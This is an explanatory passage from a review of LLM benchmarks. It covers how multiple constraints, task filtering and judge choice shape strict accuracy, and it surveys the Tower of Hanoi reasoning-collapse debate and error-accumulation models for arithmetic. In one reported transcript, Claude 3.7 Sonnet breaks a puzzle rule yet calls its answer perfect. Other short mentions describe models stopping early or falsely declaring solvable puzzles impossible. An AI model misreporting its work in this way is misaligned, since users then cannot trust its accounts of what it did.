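| 1 | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| 2 | 47% | 23% | 23% |
| 3 | 51% | 17% | 17% |

For 22 of the 23 models, per-condition accuracy was higher with three constraints than with one, and for the other it was unchanged. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's per-condition accuracy rose from 31% to 34%, while its strict accuracy fell from 31% to 2%. Per-condition accuracy alone therefore suggests that the model got slightly better at following instructions, even though it almost stopped giving fully compliant answers.

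Compounding alone reproduces the average fall almost exactly, but the failures may still not be independent, because two effects could be cancelling out. Questions differ widely in difficulty. Qwen3-32B met all constraints on 73% of the primary-school problems but 18% of those from a competition, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Failures therefore cluster in the harder questions, which raises strict accuracy above the prediction. Mixing easy and hard constraints in one question has the opposite effect. If a model meets one constraint 90% of the time and another 10%, and the two are independent, it will meet both 9% of the time, while their average of 50% predicts 25%.

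Qwen3-14B's strict accuracy rose from 41% on questions with two constraints to 48% on questions with three, and two smaller Qwen3 models also improved. Fu and colleagues suggest that having more constraints may help models follow each one. A simpler explanation is that the questions with three constraints contain easier constraints. Adding a constraint to an otherwise identical request can only raise strict accuracy if it makes the others easier to meet. But the pairs and triples contain different constraints, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. The seven-point rise could also be chance, since each group had only 140 questions.

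MathIF's strict accuracy also does not measure whether the model solved the maths problem. Qwen3-14B, the best model at following instructions, answered 71% of the problems correctly without constraints and 64% with them. Requiring a correct answer as one more condition would lower every model's strict accuracy.

### How task selection can flatten the average

ComplexIF includes a task only if a strong model, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, met every constraint in at least one of eight attempts. This solvability filter removes impossible tasks, which would otherwise count against every model. But it removes more of the hard constraints from long tasks than from short ones, because a task with one hard constraint is more likely to pass the filter than a task with two.

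Suppose half of all constraints are easy and half are hard, and the strong model meets easy ones 90% of the time and hard ones 10%, independently. A single hard constraint survives eight attempts 57% of the time, but a pair of them survives only 8% of the time. Now test a weaker model that meets easy constraints 60% of the time and hard ones 5%, however many there are:

| Constraints per task | Share of hard constraints after filtering | Weaker model's per-condition accuracy |
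|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 40% |
| 2 | 28% | 44% |
| 3 | 24% | 47% |

The weaker model's average rises by seven points although its ability to meet each kind of constraint hasn't changed. If the average had stayed at 40%, it would have masked a decline in that ability, with the pass rate on easy constraints falling from 60% to 51% at three constraints.

It isn't clear whether this happened in ComplexIF. After filtering, about 65% of the tasks had a single constraint, so Xu and colleagues rebalanced the set by capping each constraint type at 50 tasks and favoring tasks with more constraints. The cap evens out the types over the whole benchmark, but not necessarily at each number of constraints. The mix matters because models met 53% of formatting constraints on average but only 20% of sentence constraints. Replacing sentence constraints with formatting constraints in a fifth of cases would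 raise the average by about seven points, as much as the rise from one constraint to two. A decline as steep as Vasileva's would lower 33.4% to about 28% at three constraints, and a shift of that size in the mix could easily hide it.

MathIF has no such filter, but Fu and colleagues removed incompatible combinations by hand before sampling 30 pairs and 15 triples. A constraint such as answering entirely in Chinese can't be combined with constraints on English capitals, so fewer combinations can include it. With only 15 triples, the sample could also contain more easy constraints by chance.

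*SEQUOR* filters individual constraints instead of whole tasks. It kept a constraint only if every AI judge rated it satisfiable in at least 70% of 100 contexts and it passed similar tests for being neither trivial nor subjective. Such a filter changes the level of per-condition accuracy, but it shouldn't change the trend as constraints are added, as long as short and long tasks draw constraints from the same pool.

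Two other designs better test whether constraints get harder when combined. Jiang and colleagues built each FollowBench request by adding one constraint at a time to the same starting instruction, so the longer versions keep the earlier constraints. Per-condition accuracy fell as constraints were added, although the later constraints may have been harder on their own. Purpura et al. balanced 21 constraint types across lists of one to twenty constraints, and average compliance dropped clearly only beyond about fifteen.

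That second result supports the idea that each constraint need not get much harder as the list grows, but the test was fairly lenient. All seven models met several of the constraints, such as having a clear purpose, at least 99% of the time, which leaves little room for a decline. The graders also gave partial credit and counted half marks as a pass.

### Changing the judge

Rubric scores are also uncertain because they depend on which model does the grading. Xu and colleagues had three models grade the same answers. Averaged over the fourteen tested models, strict accuracy was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B (an open model from OpenAI) and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. Each tested model's highest and lowest scores differed by 5 to 9 points.

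Strict scoring magnifies small differences between judges. If a model meets 90.6% of items and tasks average 6.8 items, the independence prediction for strict accuracy is 51%. A slightly more lenient judge that passes 92.6% of items would raise it to 59%. This eight-point difference is about as large as the largest gap between the judges.

The ranking of models hardly changed between judges, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 for any two. The judges were less consistent on individual items. Two judges agreed on 93% to 95% of the items they graded, but they would agree on about 85% by chance, since about 90% of the items pass under any judge. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.53 and 0.64. Errors on single items probably average out over thousands of items, but a judge's general leniency doesn't.

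Human graders aren't a perfect standard either. When Jiang and colleagues asked three experts whether answers met every constraint, the experts agreed with each other 85% of the time. The researchers' AI judge matched the experts' majority verdict 88% of the time when its prompt showed how the request had grown one constraint at a time, and 79% of the time without that history.

Xu and colleagues found no clear sign that GPT-OSS 120B, which was both a judge and one of the models tested, favoured its own answers. It scored itself 2.8 points higher than the other two judges did, but it was just as lenient with some unrelated weak models and stricter with strong ones.

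Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the rubric tasks and their items, and a task stayed in the set only if the model had produced an answer that met every item. It then ranked first among the fourteen models. The other two judges also ranked it first, so lenient grading of its own work can't be the only reason. But changing the judge can't remove any advantage it gained from the way the tasks were selected.

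## Tower of Hanoi: did reasoning collapse or did the scoring make it look so?

The longest tasks in ComplexIF have twenty conditions. A puzzle solution may have to meet thousands, because every move must be legal and one illegal move invalidates the solution. In June 2025, researchers at Apple used such puzzles to argue that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses once a problem is complex enough, even when the models have room to keep thinking. Critics replied that the test mostly measured how well models write out long lists.

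### Four puzzles and one strict score

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write long working notes before they answer. They mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without this "thinking", and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which answers without it. Some tests also include OpenAI's o3-mini. The team could set the size of each puzzle:

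- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding into the single empty space or jumping over one checker of the other colour.
- **River Crossing:** take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
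- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order by moving only the top blocks.

For each puzzle size, the team collected 25 answers per model, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. A program then carried out the moves one by one and counted a solution as correct only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal. The solution didn't have to be the shortest.

| Puzzle | Shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
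|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 127 moves with 7 disks, 255 with 8 | starting at 7 or 8 disks |
| Checker Jumping | 24 moves with 4 checkers of each colour | 4 of each colour |
| River Crossing | 11 moves with 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | roughly proportional to the number of blocks | DeepSeek-R1 solved 44.1% with 4 blocks and almost none with 30 |

On the smallest puzzles, models without extended thinking did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the largest. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote longer reasoning, then shorter reasoning near the point of collapse, although they were far below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this as a limit on how far extra thinking can help.

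They also put the solution algorithm for Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as without the algorithm. This surprised the team, since finding a solution should take more work than following one. But the Hanoi algorithm is a standard textbook example, so the models probably knew it already. The algorithm for Checker Jumping was a search that tries every possible move and backs out of dead ends. It doesn't specify which move to make, so the model still has to do most of the search itself.

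### How compounding turns 99.9% into a collapse

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, object that the Apple team never compared its results with what compounding alone would produce. With p for the accuracy per move, the independence prediction for a Hanoi puzzle with n disks is:

strict accuracy(n) = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
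|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 1.7% | 66% |

Adding a disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves, because the solver has to shift the whole smaller stack twice. The success rate is therefore roughly squared with each disk:

strict accuracy(n + 1) = p × strict accuracy(n)²

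If a model's error rate per move stays the same, a model that solves 70% of puzzles at one size will solve about 49% with one more disk, then 24%, 6% and 0.3%. On a graph of accuracy against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse.

DeepSeek-R1's scores fit this pattern. It solved 18.2% of the puzzles with 8 disks, which corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate it would solve about 43% of puzzles with 7 disks and 3% with 9. Shojaee and colleagues report that it collapsed at 9 disks, but a model with a true success rate of 3% would fail all of 25 attempts more than 40% of the time. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also attributes the collapse on Hanoi to an accumulation of small random errors, based on a version of the puzzle with shuffled disk labels.

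A sudden fall is therefore poor evidence about how a model reasons. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that genuine algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually, while pattern matching would collapse abruptly. But they also give the formula above and note that it leads to a sharp collapse. Their test would therefore mistake a model that carries out the right algorithm with a small, constant error rate for one that is pattern matching.

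Compounding explains the shape of the fall in strict accuracy but not the per-move error rate. A per-move accuracy of 99.3% means about one mistake every 150 moves, even though each move in the puzzle follows from a simple rule.

### Lawsen's objections and the Apple team's replies

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus. Shojaee and colleagues answered it and other criticism in an appendix to their revised paper.

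Lawsen estimates that each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so a 64,000-token answer has room for 12 disks (about 41,000 tokens) but not 13 (about 82,000). An earlier draft put the limit at about seven disks, close to the observed collapse, because it assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step. Commenters pointed out that they don't. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models choose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continues but "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

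Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reply that the models started to fail at 100 to 200 moves, far below the limit. With 10 disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 100 of 1,023. They also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks. This answers the claim that the models ran out of space, including the version by Khan and colleagues. Khan and colleagues call a collapse at around 13 disks inevitable and say that it matches the Apple results, but the models in the Apple study had already collapsed by 9 disks.

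The reply is weaker against the claim that models choose to stop. The program gives zero both to a model that breaks a rule and to one that writes 100 correct moves and then declines to continue. Counting each kind of failure would separate the two explanations better than reporting a typical position does. Utsho and colleagues later made a similar distinction, recording "fail" for a complete but wrong solution and "collapse" for an answer that was incomplete or that the program couldn't read.

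The original River Crossing test included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. Lawsen correctly points out that these puzzles have no solution, so every model was bound to score zero on them. The revised paper includes only solvable puzzles, with a boat for two people when there are two or three pairs and a boat for three when there are four or five.

But Shojaee and colleagues don't plainly admit the mistake in their reply. They write that from six pairs on, the best boat size is four and "the puzzle dynamics shift considerably", which makes those sizes less suitable for testing planning. They are right that the change doesn't affect their main finding, because most models had already collapsed at three pairs.

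Lawsen also argues that models got zero for correctly recognising impossible puzzles. But when Khan and colleagues gave River Crossing to OpenAI's o4-mini without tools, it sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". Because a model that says a puzzle can't be solved may only be giving up, a test that credits models for recognising impossible puzzles would also need to include solvable ones and penalise models for calling those impossible.

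The original Blocks World prompt asked for the minimum sequence of moves, but the checking program accepted any legal solution. Lawsen argues that models may have wasted effort looking for the shortest solution, which is a much harder problem. The revised paper drops the word "minimum" from the prompt, although its main text still describes the objective that way. The replies don't discuss the change.

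Instead of asking for every move, Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Listing all 32,767 moves would take about 330,000 tokens. The models wrote the program in under 5,000 tokens with "very high accuracy", though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable figure.

Shojaee and colleagues answer a related question about tools by saying that they wanted to test reasoning, and that a program would give the answer without showing whether the model understood it. They compare this to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand.

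The two results are compatible, since a model can know the Hanoi algorithm and still make a mistake while carrying out its 255 steps. The remaining disagreement is about whether such a mistake is a failure of reasoning. Khan and colleagues say it isn't, and show that o4-mini could solve River Crossing with 20 pairs and a boat for four once it could run Python. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, also had Python but failed on this puzzle because it chose a flawed strategy and didn't notice, so access to Python isn't always enough.

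**Random sampling.** Models normally choose each token at random according to its probability, so a long answer has many chances for an unlucky draw. Shojaee and colleagues therefore ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which makes it always choose the most likely token. It still collapsed, at 8 disks instead of 9. In Blocks World it failed at 4 blocks, where it had solved 44.1% of the puzzles with sampling. This rules out unlucky draws as the only cause, but it doesn't rule out compounding errors. A model whose most likely token is wrong once every 150 moves will still fail on a long puzzle. Temperature zero also gives practically the same answer every time, so repeated attempts add little information.

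### What the first wrong move shows

If errors are independent and the error rate is constant, the first mistake comes at about the same move however long the puzzle is. At the rate calculated for DeepSeek-R1, half of all long attempts would fail by about move 104. This is close to the typical position that Shojaee and colleagues report for 10 disks, although they were describing several models. Failing after only 10% of the solution is evidence against the models running out of space, but it is expected if errors compound.

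Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first mistake in Hanoi came before move 50 with 12 disks but after more than 100 moves with 10, which is harder to reconcile with compounding errors. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the complete solution for 10, so a model following it has to write the same early moves in both puzzles. Those moves can't be harder in themselves, so the model must be treating the larger puzzle differently. It may work less carefully when the answer will be long, or try to shorten the solution.

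Models also typically failed River Crossing with three pairs at about move 4 of 11. At 99.3% accuracy per move, a model would solve an 11-move puzzle 93% of the time. Failing at move 4 on average suggests an accuracy of about 75% per move, which compounds to 4% over eleven moves. Although this result is consistent with compounding, the low accuracy per move explains nearly all of it, so a more lenient score would still have shown that the models were bad at River Crossing.

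In one transcript in the revised paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to take two pairs across and repeatedly rejected legal moves because it thought they broke the rule about agents. It then made a move that did break the rule, missed the violation and called its answer perfect.

Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models have seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles in training. Lawsen instead points out that a Hanoi solver can find each move with a simple rule, while some shorter puzzles require searching through many options. Both explanations imply that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty across different puzzles.

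### Partial credit after an illegal move

Strict accuracy gives an attempt that goes wrong on the last of 1,023 moves the same score as one that breaks a rule immediately. Per-condition accuracy would separate them, but it is hard to define here because each move depends on the position left by the earlier moves.

Suppose a model tries to move a disk that has another disk on top of it. A grader could ignore the illegal move and keep checking, but the actual position would no longer match the one the model's later moves were based on. The grader might then count sensible moves as illegal and let mistakes pass.

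The grader could instead compare the answer line by line with the shortest solution. But one harmless extra move near the start would shift every later move by one line, so a legal solution could score close to zero. This score would also reward very limited knowledge. In the shortest solution, every second move shifts the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the pegs. A program that followed only this rule would match about half of the moves.

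Counting legal moves doesn't work either. There is always a legal move in Hanoi until the puzzle is finished, so a player who picked legal moves at random would have a per-condition accuracy of 100% without making progress toward the solution.

Scoring by the position of the first illegal move avoids most of these problems, but it ignores everything after that move. Dividing the position by the length of the solution can also mislead. An attempt that fails at move 4 of 11 in River Crossing scores 36%, while one that fails at move 100 of 1,023 in Tower of Hanoi scores 10%, although the Hanoi attempt lasted 25 times as many moves.

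A better way to measure accuracy per move is to give the model a correct position, ask for the next move, and repeat this for many positions. An earlier mistake then can't affect a later move, but this no longer tests whether the model can keep track of the position over a long solution.

### Splitting the puzzle into smaller steps

If long outputs caused the collapse, asking for a few moves at a time should prevent it. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Each prompt gave the current position and asked for a fixed number of moves. They ran 10 trials for each number of disks from 3 to 10. The model still failed consistently with about 8 or more disks, so output length can't be the whole explanation.

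They also had two copies of the model take turns. This worked worse, with problems starting at 4 disks. In most trials the pair made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal, so counting legal moves doesn't measure progress.

On River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. It had little trouble with two-person boats, including on the three-pair puzzle that the Apple team's models failed. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, but reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The 100-pair puzzles take 197 crossings, but the crossings repeat a simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back. The result shows that a model can write nearly 200 correct moves in a row when the pattern is simple, and that the longest puzzle is not always the hardest.

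In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time while a program tracked the disks, blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. One mistake no longer ruined the attempt, so compounding errors alone shouldn't have caused a collapse. Yet both models failed at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once, because they got stuck in loops. With 8 disks, when they returned to an earlier position, they continued the same way as before about 40% of the time. The team ran each test only once, and the models saw their full history of moves at every step, which may have encouraged the repetition.

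Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got the opposite result by removing the history. Their system, MAKER, solved Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that isn't a reasoning model. Each call covered a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position.

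The system also corrected errors by voting. It kept asking for answers until one of them was three votes ahead of any other, and it discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. If the model is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the correct answer wins by a margin of d votes is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per move, a model without voting would solve 10 disks 36% of the time and would have practically no chance of solving 20. Voting with a margin of three votes lowers the error rate to about one in a billion per move and raises the chance of solving 20 disks to about 99.9%, but it requires at least three million calls to the model.

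"Zero errors" refers to the moves that won the vote, since individual answers were sometimes wrong. The run also didn't test planning, because the prompt contained the strategy. But in a preliminary test of several models, Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as they added disks. This suggests that moves in larger puzzles are no harder than moves in smaller ones, and that the early failures with 12 disks came from having to write the whole solution at once.

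The different inputs may explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at 8 disks with short steps while a weaker model succeeded at 20 in MAKER. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues largely reused the Apple prompts, which don't contain the strategy. In MAKER, the model only had to apply a rule, and it could tell from the previous move whether to move the smallest disk next.

### Where voting fails

Voting works only if the correct answer is the most common one. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that this holds for Hanoi but not for Checker Jumping. When o4-mini made one Hanoi move per call, its error rate on any move was at most 8% in puzzles with up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping it made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time.

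An average over all moves would hide these hard ones. Suppose a model solves a 255-move puzzle with perfect accuracy on 253 moves and 20% accuracy on the other two. Its average accuracy is 99.4%, which would give a strict accuracy of 20% if every move were equally hard, but its true strict accuracy is 4%. Voting lowers accuracy on the hard moves because the wrong answer usually wins. If an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the chance of getting each hard move right falls from 20% to 1.5%.

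Real results show the same effect. With voting, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 checkers of each colour, none with 15 and 96% with 16. Length alone can't explain the collapse at 15, because accuracy recovered on the longer puzzle.

The hard moves mostly involve copying. The model has to write out the new board after each move, and o4-mini tended to drop one "R" from a long row of identical letters. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, part of the collapse on Checker Jumping in their setup comes from how the board is written.

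Their own method, LEAD, asks for the next eight moves instead of one whenever the votes disagree. It starts from the current position and from the previous one, and votes on the predictions for the move in question. Models often got a hard move right when they approached it from an earlier position. The table compares success rates over 50 attempts, with the solution strategy in every prompt:

| Model | Checkers of each colour | Moves | One move per call | With voting | LEAD |
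|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

The improvement required many more tokens. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini used about 7 million per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting on single moves.

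These results support Shojaee and colleagues' claim that models can fail to carry out a strategy they have been given. They don't support a fixed limit on the size of puzzle a model can solve, because the same model can score 0% or 100% depending on how much of the solution it handles at once and how the system combines its answers.

### How models of 2026 do

Newer models get further without such help, but they still fail on larger puzzles. In April 2026, Utsho and colleagues reported on six models and nine kinds of puzzle. They used strict scoring and measured difficulty in levels instead of disk counts. Every model reliably solved the two easiest levels of Hanoi, but only Google's Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth. In Checker Jumping, several models failed from the second level and all had collapsed by the fifth or sixth. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro lasted longest.

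Some Checker Jumping solutions marked correct may break the rules. The rules allow jumps only over a checker of the other colour, but the published checking procedure accepts a jump over any checker.

The strongest models tested can now solve River Crossing, the puzzle on which the 2025 models did worst relative to solution length. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro remained stable at every level, while the others often failed from the second level onwards. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro also succeed on its block-stacking tasks.

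Running code still makes the biggest difference on long, exact tasks. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models on logic circuits of increasing depth. Without tools, both models collapsed on deep circuits, but their accuracy per step stayed much more stable when they could run code. None of these puzzle tests covers models released in the second half of 2026, so the newest models may fail only at considerably larger sizes, with or without code.

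## Arithmetic and other long repetitive tasks: do errors compound independently?

The compounding formula that critics applied to Tower of Hanoi assumes that a model makes mistakes at the same rate on every step, however long the task is. Arithmetic is useful for testing this assumption because researchers can make sums as long as they like and a program can check every digit.

### Exact answers on larger problems

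In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, ChatGPT and several other models on three tasks that combine many small steps. The first was multiplying numbers of up to five digits. The second was choosing the numbers with the largest sum from a list of whole numbers, without choosing two that are next to each other. From 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the right choice is 3 and 5. Programmers solve this with dynamic programming, which builds the solution from solutions to shorter lists. The third was a logic puzzle about who lives in which house.

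Only completely correct answers counted, and accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero as the problems grew. According to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right but only 4% of four-digit ones. As with GPT-3's additions, compounding alone can't explain that drop. With the same accuracy per digit of the answer, GPT-4 would have got about 49% of the four-digit problems right. With the same accuracy per one-digit multiplication, of which the smaller problem has nine and the larger sixteen, it would have got 39%.

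Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but Quanta Magazine reports that it got only 2% right when multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit number. Training it to write out its steps didn't help with larger problems.

Dziri and colleagues concluded that models match pieces of calculation they have seen before instead of learning to put steps together. They represented each calculation as a graph, with a node for every intermediate result, and counted how often parts of each test problem's graph had appeared in the training data. Those parts had appeared more often for problems the model got right. This is only a correlation, and the common pieces may also be the easy ones.

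They also found that models can reach a correct answer despite making mistakes along the way. When models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size they hadn't trained on, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one mistake in the working. If each step were a condition, those answers would all fail under strict accuracy.

The paper's theoretical argument is essentially the compounding formula, adjusted for the small chance that a wrong step still leads to the right answer. Dziri and colleagues note that it applies to any imperfect way of estimating the steps. It therefore can't be used to tell pattern matching from careless execution, and neither can a sudden collapse on Hanoi.

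The scores themselves are out of date. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models got over 90% of three-digit multiplications right without writing any reasoning, although frontier models still could not do five-digit ones this way.

### Digits that are easy to get right

Models often got some digits of a wrong product right. To see which digits a model could get without doing the whole calculation, Dziri and colleagues measured how much the digits of the question reveal about each digit of the answer:

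relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about a digit Y of the answer, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once someone knows the digits X of the question. In four-digit multiplication, the last digits of the two numbers determine the last digit of the product, so the gain is 1. The first digits of the two numbers give a gain of 0.79 for the first digit of the product. But for the digits next to the ends of the product, the best pair of input digits gives a gain of only about 0.1.

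As this predicts, the models got the first and last digits right much more often than the whole product. Partial credit on the list task has the same problem. Knowing the first three numbers removes 97% of the uncertainty about whether to choose the first one, so a model can score well on individual choices without solving the rest of the list.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, tracked individual digits of the product while training small transformers on four-digit multiplication. The networks quickly learned the first digit and the last two digits of the eight-digit product, and later a fourth digit. They never learned the middle four, and less than 1% of their answers were entirely correct. A larger, twelve-layer network did no better.

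Suppose a network always gets the four outer digits of an eight-digit answer right and guesses the four middle digits, with a 10% chance on each. Its per-condition accuracy would be 55%, but its strict accuracy would be only 0.01%. Raising 55% to the eighth power gives 0.8%, about 80 times too high, because the calculation treats all eight digits as equally hard.

Bai and colleagues got the same small architecture to 100% accuracy on four-digit multiplication by including worked steps in the training examples and gradually removing them, so the architecture was able to represent a solution. Networks trained this way had learned to combine digits from distant positions, as computing the middle digits of a product requires. The earlier failure was therefore due to how the network was trained, which is a narrower explanation than a general inability to compose steps.

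### Small errors that add up to a wrong token

Suvrat Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli, in *A model of errors in transformers*, explain the failures differently. At each step of a long sum, a model needs to attend to only a few tokens, such as one digit from each number and a carry. They argue that models also attend slightly to irrelevant tokens, and that the resulting small errors add up as the text gets longer. A small error doesn't change the output, because the model still picks the token closest to its internal result. The model writes a wrong token only when the accumulated error crosses a threshold.

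Their formula rests on four assumptions:

1. On a given task and prompt, the model behaves like a small transformer whose parameters differ slightly from those of an ideal one that never makes mistakes. These parameters stay the same at every length.
2. The model writes a wrong token exactly when the size of its error exceeds a threshold, τ.
3. The largest error in an answer can point in q independent directions. In each direction it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and the same variance.
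4. That variance grows with the length of the task, c, as σ²c^(2α), where σ and α don't depend on length.

If the errors from different tokens are unrelated, α is 1/2, and if they all push the same way, α is 1. Raju and Netrapalli set it to 1. An answer is then correct if the squared errors in the q directions add up to less than τ², which gives:

accuracy(c) = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2), where r = qσ²/τ²

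γ(x, y) = ∫₀^y t^(x−1) e^(−t) dt, and Γ(x) is the same integral taken to infinity

The formula has two parameters to fit. The noise rate r determines how soon accuracy starts to fall. At length c, the average squared error is rc² times the squared threshold, so it equals the squared threshold when c is 1/√r. The other parameter, q, is roughly the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly replace the right one, and a higher q makes accuracy fall more steeply.

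With q = 2, the formula simplifies to:

accuracy(c) = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

The table uses r = 0.0001 and compares the result with independent errors at a constant rate of 0.46% per step, chosen so that the two curves agree at length 100:

| Length | Accumulated noise | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
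| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

When noise accumulates, accuracy stays high for longer and then falls faster. With q = 14 and the same r, accuracy would be almost 100% at length 50, 55% at 100 and 0.2% at 200.

At very long lengths, accumulated noise predicts the higher accuracy. When y is small, e^(−t) is close to 1 throughout the integral, so γ(x, y) is approximately y^x/x. Substituting this into the formula gives:

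accuracy(c) ≈ (q/(2rc²))^(q/2) / Γ(q/2 + 1)

For long tasks, the accuracy predicted by the noise formula falls with length c as c^(−q) when α = 1, and as c^(−αq) in general. The paper's main text gives the exponent as −2αq, twice as large, which contradicts its appendix. With q = 2 and α = 1, doubling the length of a long task therefore cuts accuracy to about a quarter, whereas the main text's exponent would give a sixteenth. Any power of c eventually falls more slowly than the exponential that independent errors would produce, but an ordinary test couldn't detect the difference. On 200 problems of length 2,000, the noise formula predicts an average of 0.5 correct answers, and independent errors would give 0.02.

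### Eight tasks and one failure

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The eight tasks were reversing a list, a chain of small multiplications and additions, the list problem from *Faith and Fate*, Tower of Hanoi with shuffled disk labels, ordinary addition, addition by a prescribed method, binary addition, and multiplication by 7,869. They gave no partial credit, so the study can't show how per-condition accuracy changed.

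The formula fitted most of the curves well, while a constant, independent error rate per token did not. The fitted noise rates can be converted into the length at which the average squared error reaches the squared threshold. Accuracy at that length is between about 55% and 70% for these tasks:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list (items) | 61 | 66 | 141 |
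| Tower of Hanoi (moves) | 62 | 34 | 115 |
| Binary addition (digits) | 11 | 15 | 14 |
| Multiplying by 7,869 (digits) | 7 | 8 | 11 |

The formula also had systematic errors, such as overestimating Flash's accuracy on short lists. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different methods for different lengths, which would break the first assumption. When the prompt prescribed a method, Pro's results followed the curve.

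But the fit for Pro with a prescribed method has a q of 0.56, and half an error direction has no clear meaning. On the chain of multiplications and additions, q was 13.9 for Flash, 2.8 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.0 for Pro, although all three had the same possible wrong answers. So q may be better understood as setting the steepness of the curve. It is also unclear from the data whether the attention errors are correlated, since α = 1/2 and α = 1 fit about equally well.

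The best evidence for the attention explanation comes from changing the prompt. Raju and Netrapalli had Flash rewrite the numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, so that 34 became 3x + 4 and each digit carried a label for its place. This raised the length in the last row of the table from 7 to 16 digits, beyond Pro's result with the ordinary prompt. However, the new prompt also told Flash to check its copying carefully, which may account for some of the gain.

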